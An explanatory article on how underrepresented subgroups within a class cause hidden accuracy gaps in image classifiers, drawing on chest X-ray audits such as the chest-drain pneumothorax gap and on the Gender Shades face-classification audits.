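# Underrepresented subgroups within a class and accuracy gaps in image classifiers

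## What is an underrepresented subgroup inside a class?

An underrepresented subgroup is a set of images within one class that share a property the class label does not record and make up only a small part of that class in the training data. For example, a data set with the labels "cat" and "dog" contains many breeds but does not label them. If one dog photograph in a hundred shows a Chihuahua, a classifier can learn to recognise dogs well and Chihuahuas badly, and the total number of dog photographs would not show this. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses breeds as an example and explains that a model might fail on one because the data set has few pictures of it or because it looks like the other animal. In both cases the breed has a disproportionate number of errors, so we cannot tell from the errors alone whether scarcity caused them.

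### Classifiers and their scores

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Developers fit the network to labelled training images, using a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers in small steps to reduce the mean error over all those images. This is called average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation, and it gives every image equal weight. The developers then score the classifier on test images, which they kept out of training. While computing the scores for an image, the network turns the image into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, called the embedding. Images that are alike in ways that matter to the task tend to have embeddings close to one another.

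Accuracy is the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the fraction of images in a class that the classifier assigns to that class. Positive predictive value is the fraction of images assigned to a class that belong to it. For a yes-or-no label, recall and positive predictive value depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random image from the class gets a higher score than a random image from outside it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

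A subgroup's count is the number of its training images, and its share is that count divided by the count for the whole class. How well the images cover the subgroup also depends on their variety. Fifty photographs of one stove show far less of what stoves look like than one photograph each of fifty stoves, although the count is the same.

Formally, any set of images could count as a subgroup, even the set that a classifier got wrong, where its accuracy is zero by definition. Sohoni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that subgroups are "meaningful". In their mathematical model, this means that each subgroup forms its own bell-shaped cluster among the features that underlie the images. A researcher with a test set usually takes the simpler approach of choosing the property that defines the subgroup (a breed, a type of tumour, a household's income) before looking at the errors.

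Suppose that a test set has 1,000 images of each of two classes, in the same proportions as the training set, and that 5% of one class forms a subgroup. The classifier correctly classifies 25 of the 50 images in the subgroup (50%) and 912 of the other 950 (96%), so recall for the class is 937 out of 1,000, or 0.937. A check for class imbalance would find no problem, because the two classes are equal in size. The 46-point accuracy gap between the subgroup and the rest of the class lowers the class recall by only 2.3 points, and few people would investigate such a small difference.

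The arithmetic behind this is a weighted mean. If p is the subgroup's share within the class in the test set, then

class recall = (1 − p) × recall on the rest + p × recall on the subgroup

With p at 0.05, the classifier could miss every image of the subgroup and still reach a class recall of 0.912. AUC has the same weakness because it also averages over the images of the class. Measures that people use for classes of unequal size don't help much either. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the class recalls, weights small and large classes equally but doesn't change the weights within each class. Bellinger, Corizzo and Japkowicz (2023), in *Performance Estimation bias in Class Imbalance with Minority Subconcepts*, found on 16 tabular data sets that such overall scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with scores on the largest subgroup of the smaller class, but only about 0.5 with scores on the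 smallest. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, would expose the failure in the example. However, it requires subgroup labels, and fifty test images give only a rough estimate of a recall of 0.50.

### Four situations that look alike

Suppose a classifier of household objects keeps failing on wood-burning stoves. At least four kinds of training set could cause this. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of training methods, formally defines and names each one.

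| Situation | What the training set might hold | Name in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare class | 40 stoves of all kinds, against 1,000 chairs | Class imbalance |
| Rare subgroup in a common class | 1,000 stoves, 50 of them wood-burning | Attribute imbalance |
| Subgroup that lacks a spurious feature | 1,000 stoves, most of them under an extractor hood, which the wood-burning ones lack | Spurious correlation |
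| Subgroup absent from training | 1,000 stoves, none of them wood-burning | Attribute generalization |

Their definitions start from a division of the image into core features c, which make the label true, and attributes a, which do not. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The last factor is the frequency of the class, so a rare class starts with a lower probability. The middle factor accounts for the attributes. If extractor hoods are much more common in photographs of stoves than elsewhere, a hood raises the probability of "stove", and a stove without one doesn't get that increase. P(a | y, c) is small for a rare subgroup, which lowers the classifier's confidence, according to Yang and colleagues. For an absent subgroup, P(a | y, c) is zero.

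The equation is limited because it does not include the number of images. It gives the same value for 50 wood-burning stoves in 1,000 images as for 50,000 in a million, though 50,000 photographs give a classifier much more to learn from. An attribute that is equally rare in every class also drops out of the middle factor, so any harm from its rarity must come from how a real classifier learns from a finite sample.

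Scarcity and spurious features are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a subgroup that lacks a spurious feature is nearly always a minority of its class too. If 95% of stoves have a hood, only 5% are hoodless. Looking at the other classes helps separate the two. If sinks and refrigerators also have hoods, a hood no longer distinguishes stoves. If the classifier still fails on wood-burning stoves, the more likely causes are that it saw too few of them or that they are hard to recognise. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe a medical example in which the chest drain, a tube that treats a collapsed lung, appears in most of the X-rays that show the condition.

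Real data sets often combine these situations. Six of the 12 that Yang and colleagues examined contain more than one. Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs that researchers often use, has three. Its smaller class is waterbirds, most of them appear over water, and the smallest group, waterbirds over land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A low score on that group is weak evidence that scarcity lowers accuracy, since the background alone could explain it.

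Complete absence is easier to study in isolation because an experimenter can leave some kinds of object out. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories and then tested them on kinds missing from the training set. Their largest test used 25 categories from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, with 383 kinds in training and 3,872 held out. Accuracy on the missing kinds was 29 to 40 points lower on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 (a set of very small images) and on BREEDS, a benchmark that divides ImageNet classes to test this. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with 3,427 species in training, the drop was only 7 to 13 points, perhaps because the missing species had more close relatives in the training set.

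The held-out ImageNet kinds come from a larger release of the collection, so some of the drop there could reflect harder pictures. BREEDS draws its training and held-out kinds from the same pool and shows drops of similar size, so harder pictures cannot explain the whole drop. Su and colleagues also recorded the networks' confidence (the score of the winning label), which fell by only 2 to 16 points on missing kinds. When they degraded ordinary test images with blur, noise and similar effects until a network lost as much accuracy as it had on missing kinds, its confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for missing kinds. A user who treats low scores as a warning would therefore get a weaker warning for an unfamiliar kind of stove than for a blurred photograph of a familiar one. The networks were trained on no images of the missing kinds, so these experiments don't show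 how much of the lost accuracy the first fifty would restore.

### Absolute and relative rarity

*Mining with Rarity*, a 2004 survey by Weiss, uses a diagram to distinguish rare classes from rare subgroups, which it calls rare cases. The diagram shows all possible inputs as a flat area divided between a rare class A and a common class B. Class A has five separate regions, one fairly large (A1) and four small (A2 to A5). Class B has one region that fills most of the area (B1) and one small region (B2). Solid lines mark the true borders, and dashed lines mark the borders a program learned from scattered examples. The program finds A1, draws small, rough borders around A3, A4 and A5, and misses A2 completely.

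Region B2 is the rare subgroup in a common class. Weiss expects rare subgroups to make up a larger part of rare classes than of common ones, and points out that a very rare class cannot contain a common subgroup. The two kinds of rarity therefore occur together in most data, so isolating the effect of a subgroup's scarcity requires cases like B2.

A subgroup can be rare in relative terms, as a small share of the data set, or in absolute terms, as a small number of images. One per cent of a data set is ten images if the set has a thousand and 100,000 if it has ten million. Weiss illustrates absolute rarity with an enlargement of region A3, where the learned border matches the true one poorly with a single example and better with many. Labelling errors are also more harmful where examples are few. In another diagram, four mislabelled points inside A1 don't change what the program learns, but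 two inside A3 make it miss the region entirely.

A subgroup is relatively rare when it makes up a small share of the examples, even if it has many of them. Weiss compares it to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find because there is so much hay. The programs Weiss had in mind build rules one condition at a time, and conditions that pick out a small group look unpromising at each step. Neural networks do not search this way, so the argument does not directly apply to image classifiers.

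Collecting more images in the same proportions raises a subgroup's count but not its share. Copying the rare images or discarding common ones raises its share but adds no new information about the subgroup. Weiss says this is why simple copying had disappointing results in some studies.

An early experiment, in Japkowicz's *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), varied training set size and class imbalance separately. It used 125 artificial problems, each based on a line divided into 2 to 32 intervals that alternated between two classes. The training sets ranged from about 300 to 5,000 points, and one class kept between all and a sixteenth of its points. With two intervals, a small neural network performed well at every level of imbalance. With more intervals, imbalance raised the error by roughly the same amount regardless of training set size. Japkowicz concluded that imbalance is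 a relative problem, but added in a footnote that too small a class is harmful in its own right. The results varied considerably between runs. The design also thinned every interval of a class equally, and Japkowicz left "imbalanced imbalances", where some parts of a class lose more points than others, for later work.

### From small disjuncts to hidden stratification

Research on rare subgroups began with programs that learned explicit rules. Fordham University's *Small Disjuncts*, an annotated history of the subject, gives the example of a rule that defines a nice day as warm and dry, or hot with a breeze. Each side of the "or" is a disjunct, and a small disjunct is one that covers only a few training examples. In 1989 Holte, Acker and Porter showed that small disjuncts produce errors far out of proportion to their size. When they applied the rule learner ID3 to positions from a chess endgame,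 disjuncts with five training examples or fewer covered 12% of the examples and contributed 57% of the errors. Deleting these disjuncts did not help, because the larger disjuncts then classified those examples and got even more of them wrong. Weiss and Hirsh extended the finding to 30 data sets in 2000. In a third of them, more than half of the test errors came from the smallest disjuncts, which together covered 10% of the correctly classified test examples.

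However, a small disjunct is part of what a program has learned, while a subgroup is part of the data. Noise can also produce small disjuncts, so a cluster of errors in one does not prove that a rare subgroup is the cause. In *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (1995), Weiss avoided this problem by using synthetic data in which the rare cases were known in advance. Wrong labels, noisy or missing measurements, and the size of the training set could make these rare cases more error-prone than common ones.

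Later work described the problem as imbalance. In *Concept-Learning in the Presence of Between-Class and Within-Class Imbalances* (2001), Japkowicz observed that the usual remedies balanced the classes but neglected the unequal subgroup sizes within each class. Japkowicz extended random resampling to correct both imbalances at once and reported a benefit, but did not claim that resampling was the best method.

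According to *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025), Jo and Japkowicz argued in 2004 that a shortage of images in a class does harm only because it breaks the class into small disjuncts, which the classifier gets wrong. If so, balancing the classes alone will not always help. In *Research on Small Disjuncts*, Weiss argues that class imbalance explains part of the high error rate of small disjuncts, because predictions of the rarer class are wrong more often and small disjuncts belong disproportionately to that class. Both accounts fit data in which small subgroups occur mainly inside small classes, so such data cannot distinguish between them. The 2025 paper describes the exact importance of within-class imbalance as an open question.

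Oakden-Rayner and colleagues observed in 2019 that medical imaging data sets use a short list of labels for a much larger range of conditions. For example, "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones. They coined the term hidden stratification for cases where a class contains unlabelled subgroups that can affect a model's performance. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) treats hidden stratification as closely related to the older work on small disjuncts.

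The newer term does not imply a particular cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list four characteristics that may make a model perform poorly on a subgroup: low prevalence, less accurate labels, subtle visual signs and spurious features. A later guideline, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, gives the most weight to low prevalence. The X-ray results in the 2019 paper only partly support that emphasis, because the model recognised one small subgroup better than the class as a whole and one large subgroup worse.

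## Which cases within a diagnosis do X-ray classifiers miss?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited three X-ray classifiers and found that they scored lowest on cases that were hard to see, poorly labelled or untreated. Most of these subgroups were small parts of their class, but one was the largest subgroup the researchers labelled. Each classifier was a DenseNet, a standard design for image recognition, trained only on the class labels. The researchers compared its results across subgroups that a radiologist had identified.

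| Class | Subgroup | Share within the class | Score on the subgroup | Score on the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | Cervical | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtle | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | 0.981 |
| Hip fracture | Subtrochanteric | 5% | Sensitivity 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Abnormal limb | Metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Abnormal limb | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | 0.91 |
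| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 80% | AUC 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Collapsed lung | Without a chest drain | 20% | AUC 0.77 | 0.87 |

### Hip fractures

The first audit used pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and a network with a near-perfect AUC of 0.994. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network detected 98.1% of all fractures, but a significantly smaller share of the subtle ones and of the cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone.

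Rarity could explain some of these results. Pertrochanteric fractures, just below the neck, were the most common, making up half of the total, and the network detected them with a sensitivity of 0.997. However, subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower, were the rarest, and the network detected a larger share of them than of cervical fractures, which were almost three times as numerous. Visibility could better explain the results on appearance. There were almost as many mildly displaced fractures (185) as moderately displaced ones (192), yet the network missed about 2% of the mild ones and none of the moderate ones. Subtle fractures are both rare and, by definition, hard to see, so either explanation could account for their low score.

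These results depend on very few errors. A sensitivity of 0.911 on 81 cervical fractures means about seven misses, and 0.900 on 38 subtle fractures means about four. Some of these misses may be the same, because every fracture has both a location and an appearance, and the published table lists the two separately. Missing one of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures would give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity from about 0.82 to almost 1, so that subgroup is too small to be evidence against scarcity as an explanation. No whole number of fractures out of 29 gives the published sensitivity of 0.957, so the researchers may have calculated the sensitivities on a different set of images from the one they counted. The differences between the subgroups and all fractures were significant only in sensitivity at the threshold used, not in AUC.

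### Abnormal limbs

The second audit is stronger evidence against scarcity as a general explanation, because the classifier did better on the smaller subgroup. MURA is a public collection of limb X-rays labeled either normal or abnormal. The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.98 for metal hardware, such as plates and screws, which made up 11% of the abnormal class, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease (worn joints), which made up 43%.

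One reason is the quality of the labels. Radiologists labelled the images during their ordinary work, and a later review found that they had marked only 60% of the images with degenerative disease as abnormal, compared with 85% of those with metal and 92% of those with fractures. If the training images had the same error rate, the network was trained to classify 40% of the images with degenerative disease as normal. Adding more images labelled this way would also add more wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant, which would make this a common problem in labels from clinical practice.

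The network detected metal better than fractures, even though fractures were nearly three times as common and had better labels. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged half of the normal images, it detected all of the metal, 89% of the fractures and 80% of the degenerative disease. The researchers attribute this difference to visibility. Metal is much denser than anything else in an X-ray, so it appears as a bright, sharp shape that remains clear when the software shrinks the image, while a fine crack may not. An easy subgroup may need fewer training images than a hard one. A small share therefore doesn't always lead to low accuracy, but the audit cannot show whether more images of metal or fractures would have helped.

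### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. For the third audit, the researchers used CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and an existing network that reproduced a well-known published result. A radiologist identified the subgroups only after reviewing the network's errors and noticing that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set so that the researchers could score cases with and without drains separately.

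The network's AUC was 17 points higher for images with drains than for those without, and its positive predictive value was 0.90 compared with 0.60. It was therefore much less reliable on the cases where a classifier would be most useful. A drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that these patients are at much lower risk. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) gives an example of how a classifier could help. In a search of 20,000 X-ray studies and their written reports for possible missed cases, a radiologist confirmed nine collapsed lungs that the original reports had not mentioned.

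The cause of the gap is harder to determine because all four of the researchers' proposed explanations apply. Undrained cases were a minority of the class and lacked the drain, a spurious feature that is easy to recognise. Untreated collapses are often small, and radiologists commonly miss them. The researchers also considered the labels more accurate for images with drains. They suggest that the drain's visibility may have widened the gap beyond the effect of imbalance alone, but they could not measure either effect.

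None of the three audits varied the number of training images in a subgroup. The researchers did that only with CIFAR-100, a dataset of small everyday photographs, where removing images of a subgroup lowered accuracy on that subgroup. An equivalent test for pneumothorax would add or remove cases without a chest drain while keeping the link between drains and the diagnosis constant. Later studies have not done this, but some have removed one of the competing explanations.

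### Does the drain gap persist in newer models?

The gap appears in more than one network and in data from more than one hospital. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result on the same collection, using drain labels from an automatic detector. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a network trained on CheXpert, a collection from a different hospital, had an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

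Newer models learn from X-rays paired with written reports and can classify a disease from its name, without further training. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of them on pneumothorax. They measured adjusted AUPRC, which summarises how many of the flagged images are true cases and corrects for how common the disease is. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on cases with drains than on those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not encouraging, because its AUC for pneumothorax on another data set was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

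Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, came closer to isolating the cause by looking only at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces by volume, so that size would be similar with and without a drain. They tested eight foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. Across the models, sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.97 with a drain and 0.38 to 0.72 without one. The undrained subgroup had only 138 images, so the figures for individual models are imprecise, but the gap appeared in all eight.

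Li and colleagues also had the models outline each collapse. If the undrained cases were harder to see, the models should have outlined them less accurately. After the researchers adapted the full networks to the task, all eight outlined the undrained cases slightly better, although the outlines were poor in both subgroups. Poor visibility is therefore unlikely to explain this gap, which leaves scarcity and the drain itself as possible explanations.

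In their data, drains were a strong clue, appearing in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. A rule that called every image with a drain a pneumothorax, and every other image normal, would be right 81% of the time. It would detect a small collapse whenever there was a drain, but never otherwise. Undrained chests were common overall, at 2,739 of the 4,758 images, but only 626 images showed an undrained chest with a collapsed lung.

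Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested whether a network that relies on drains still learns to recognise the collapse. They trained networks on data in which 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. They then tested them on images where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and on images where it was misleading (undrained collapses, and drains without a collapse). A DenseNet had an AUC of 0.995 on the matching images and 0.23 on the misleading ones. An AUC below 0.5 means it usually scored a drained chest without a collapse higher than an undrained chest with one. Two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, had AUCs of about 0.90 on the matching images and between 0.57 and 0.64 on the misleading ones.

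Without retraining the networks, Kina and Petersen then rescaled the scores of drained and undrained images separately, as if a pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. On the misleading images, the DenseNet's AUC rose to 0.73, and the two foundation models reached 0.87 and 0.89. AUCs on the other images fell to between 0.73 and 0.76. Since the networks were not retrained, they must already have learned something about how a collapsed lung looks without a drain. This suggests that the spurious feature caused much of the gap.

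The experiment does not rule out that scarcity contributed. The misleading test set compared undrained collapses only with drained chests, so it could not show how well the networks distinguished collapse from no collapse among undrained patients. Each test set had only 100 images, and the CheXpert drain labels came from an imperfect detector. The adjustment also requires a person or another program to first determine whether each patient has a drain.

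Changing the training can also help. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to build a pneumothorax classifier. After a clinician warned it about drains, the agent balanced the training images across the four combinations of drain and diagnosis, penalised the network for retaining information about drains, and applied general methods against overfitting. AUC on undrained images rose from 0.817 without these changes to 0.861 with them on one collection, from 0.873 to 0.963 on a second, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on a third, from a hospital in Nagoya.

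None of those steps adds new X-rays of undrained cases, so a lack of variety in the original images cannot have caused all the earlier errors. Balancing gives the rare subgroup more weight and weakens the link between drains and the diagnosis. Because the agent made all the changes together, the result doesn't show which effect mattered more. The final classifier had a sensitivity of 68% on undrained images and 55% on drained ones, reversing the usual gap.

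Two studies found little or no gap. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* reports that its network had a similar AUC on images without drains, while the other models in the comparison lost 5.3% to 8.8%. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of MedCLIP, one of the models Sourget and colleagues had tested. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

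The MedCLIP result is weaker counter-evidence than it seems. Pedersen and colleagues appear to have divided the images without pneumothorax by drain as well. If so, every image in the drained comparison had a drain, so the drain could not help separate the classes, and a network that relied heavily on drains could still show only a small gap. Their drain labels were also unreliable for images without pneumothorax. They inspected five of these labelled "no drain" and found a drain in three.

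Drains appeared in 1,692 of their 2,665 pneumothorax test images (63%), whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported 80% in the original audit. If that audit compared both subgroups with the same negative images, its overall AUC should be the weighted mean of the two subgroup AUCs. With drains in 80% of cases, the AUCs of 0.94 for drained cases and 0.77 for undrained cases would average 0.91. The published overall AUC is 0.87, which would require drains in about 59% of cases. Either drains were less common in the images used to calculate the AUCs, or the researchers used different negative images for each subgroup. The gap between subgroups is large in both cases, but undrained cases may have been less rare than the audit suggests.

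Chest drains can also create gaps between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax classifier performed significantly differently for men and women when drains appeared in their natural proportions, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers balanced the drains. Someone who compared only men and women could have wrongly attributed the gap to the number of images of each sex.

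### Scanners, age and visibility

Audits of other subgroups give mixed support for scarcity as an explanation. The clearest pattern in its favour concerns age. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that, in each of three public collections, AUC was highest for patients aged 40 to 64 and lower for the younger and older groups, which had fewer images. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports a 5% drop for the two youngest age groups, which were the smallest in its data. But age also affects how a chest looks and which diseases a patient is likely to have, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the number of images.

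Differences between scanners seem to have other causes. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* reports scores 6% lower on images from Fujifilm scanners than on those from Carestream scanners, the best group, and suggests that incorrect tags in some Fujifilm image files are responsible. Pedersen and colleagues trained on almost equal numbers of images from two scanner makers in the Spanish collection PadChest. Their classifier for enlarged hearts still had an AUC of 0.917 on images from one maker and 0.893 on those from the other, although the first had slightly fewer positive training images. For pneumothorax, the classifier did better on images from the maker with only 29 positive training images than on those from the maker with 219, but this result means little because the test set had just four positive images from the first maker.

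In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) made only a slight difference to an enlarged-heart classifier.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that a commercial product also did best on conspicuous findings, particularly pneumothorax and fractures, and worse on subtle or diffuse ones. The study used CT scans, which show the chest in much more detail, to confirm what was present in each X-ray, so errors in the test labels are a less likely explanation for this difference than in MURA. However, the study compared different diagnoses rather than subgroups of one, and results also varied between hospitals.

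### Reporting results by subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that regulators should not certify a medical classifier until someone has tested it carefully for hidden stratification. Otherwise, regulators could approve a product based on a single AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, even though it often fails on untreated patients.

Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), the committee of AI developers, pathologists and researchers who wrote the pathology guideline mentioned earlier, address this concern in their advice to companies seeking regulatory approval. They say that developers must define a product's intended use before collecting test images. The definition should list the disease variants, patient groups, scanner types and image defects included. The test images should cover all of these and preferably come from several hospitals in different countries, and developers should report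 confidence intervals with their results.

Confidence intervals make the cost of subgroup testing clear. To estimate a sensitivity of about 0.90 to within 0.05 in either direction, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138 cases

The Adelaide audit had 38 subtle fractures, 6% of the class. At that rate, an unselected sample would need about 2,300 fractures to include 138 subtle ones. Deliberately collecting subtle cases would require fewer fractures, but the developer would then have to reweight the results to estimate performance on all fractures.

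The coding agent that Zhao and colleagues used also wrote a user guide for its classifier, which lists separate sensitivities for patients with and without drains. The guide warns that the classifier has not been validated for patients who already have a drain, and recommends it for settings such as emergency triage and checks after procedures that can puncture a lung.

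## How do face and skin-disease classifiers perform across skin tones?

In 2017, gender classifiers from three companies misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women but less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Skin-disease classifiers also tend to score lower on dark skin, though by a smaller and less consistent margin. In both tasks, a single class, such as "female" or "malignant", includes people with different skin tones. Many public image collections contain few images of dark skin, and this scarcity is a plausible cause of the errors. However, skin tone is often correlated with hairstyle, face shape or disease, any of which could also cause errors.

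### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited products that label a photographed face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese computer-vision company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing test sets and found few darker-skinned women in either. Darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, a United States government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, and 7.4% of the 2,194 people in Adience, a benchmark for gender and age. They make up 18% of the class "female" in IJB-A and 14% in Adience.

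The researchers then built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because women held many of the seats and the populations' skin tones lie towards opposite ends of the range. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of the people in the test set and 48% of the women.

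Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin tone using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to the sun. It runs from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). Three of the six types can apply to people perceived as white, so the scale divides darker skin rather coarsely. Three annotators labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types 1 to 3 as "lighter" and 4 to 6 as "darker", partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one. They took gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products they tested did.

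| Product (2017) | Darker women | Lighter women | Darker men | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

These error rates must be the fraction of each group's faces that the product got wrong (one minus recall), although the paper defines them as one minus the positive predictive value. The average of the rates for women and men, weighted by the size of each group, almost exactly matches each product's overall error rate.

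Darker-skinned women accounted for 61% to 72% of all the errors. Much of this problem would not have shown up on the older test sets. If each group's error rate had stayed the same but the test set had Adience's mix of people, Microsoft's product would have had an overall error rate of 2.7% instead of 6.3%.

Photo quality was one possible explanation, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its portraits were consistent and its skin tones varied most. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one in the other groups. The error rate for lighter-skinned women is imprecise because the subset has only about 27 of them, but it has about 190 darker-skinned men. Cameras that expose dark skin badly would affect those men too, so poor exposure alone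 cannot explain the result. A classifier that was more likely to label darker faces "male" could still produce it, because that tendency would reduce errors on darker-skinned men while increasing them on darker-skinned women.

None of the three companies disclosed its training data, so the audit measured the accuracy gap but could not determine its cause. Darker-skinned women were scarce in the public test sets IJB-A and Adience, but that doesn't show how many were in the companies' private training sets. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that dark skin might not be fully responsible for the gap, since it might be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data.

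### The 2018 re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products on the same portraits in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to about 4% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. The error rate on lighter-skinned men barely changed because it was already close to zero. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

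The portraits evidently contained enough information to classify nearly all of the darker-skinned women correctly, so the photographs did not make the earlier errors unavoidable. Microsoft and IBM both emphasised training data when they announced their improvements, which fits the explanation that the classifiers had been trained on too few examples of such women. But neither company published the make-up of its new training set, and Raji and Buolamwini note that changes to the algorithms or the training procedure could also have contributed.

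The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. They did not have the benchmark, but *Gender Shades* described it in enough detail for them to reconstruct it. IBM made its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, but it counted only predictions with a confidence above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every prediction. The re-audit also doesn't prove that the first audit prompted the improvements, according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

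### Is skin tone itself the cause?

Researchers at two of the audited companies argued that skin tone itself is mostly not the cause of the accuracy gap. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, most of them at IBM, changed only the skin tone in real photographs of faces. They collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments as the audit. The August 2018 version of IBM's product correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and 98.5% of the lighter-skinned women.

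The researchers split each image into brightness and colour, and found that almost all the difference between light and dark skin was in brightness. They then lightened or darkened the skin, either by adding or subtracting a constant from its brightness or by giving it the same distribution of brightness values as another person's portrait. The second method was slower but looked more realistic.

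Altering the women's skin tone in the photos changed few of the product's decisions. When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin of 212 darker-skinned women, the product corrected its label for 5 of them with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. When they darkened the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women, it made no new errors with the simple method and 2 with the realistic one. They concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect.

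Skin tone probably contributed something to the errors, though most of them remained after lightening. The product had misclassified only about 35 of the darker-skinned women, so the 9 corrections amount to roughly a quarter of the errors. The realistic method also shifted the women's average score by a small but statistically significant amount.

Hair was the next suspect, because 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. The product's accuracy was:

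| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

In these portraits, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women. Based on these accuracies, the gap would shrink from about 15 points to 11 if 46% of both groups had short hair. This estimate is rough because the figures in the table don't average exactly to the overall accuracies that the paper reports, but hair length seems to explain only part of the gap.

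Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the images so that no hair was visible. They couldn't run this test on IBM's commercial product, so they trained simple classifiers on embeddings from two other networks. With one network, accuracy was 66% for darker-skinned women and 81% for lighter-skinned women. With the other, it was about 75% to 82% for darker-skinned women and 95% to 98% for lighter-skinned women. The gap persisted without hair, but this doesn't show how much the commercial product relied on hair.

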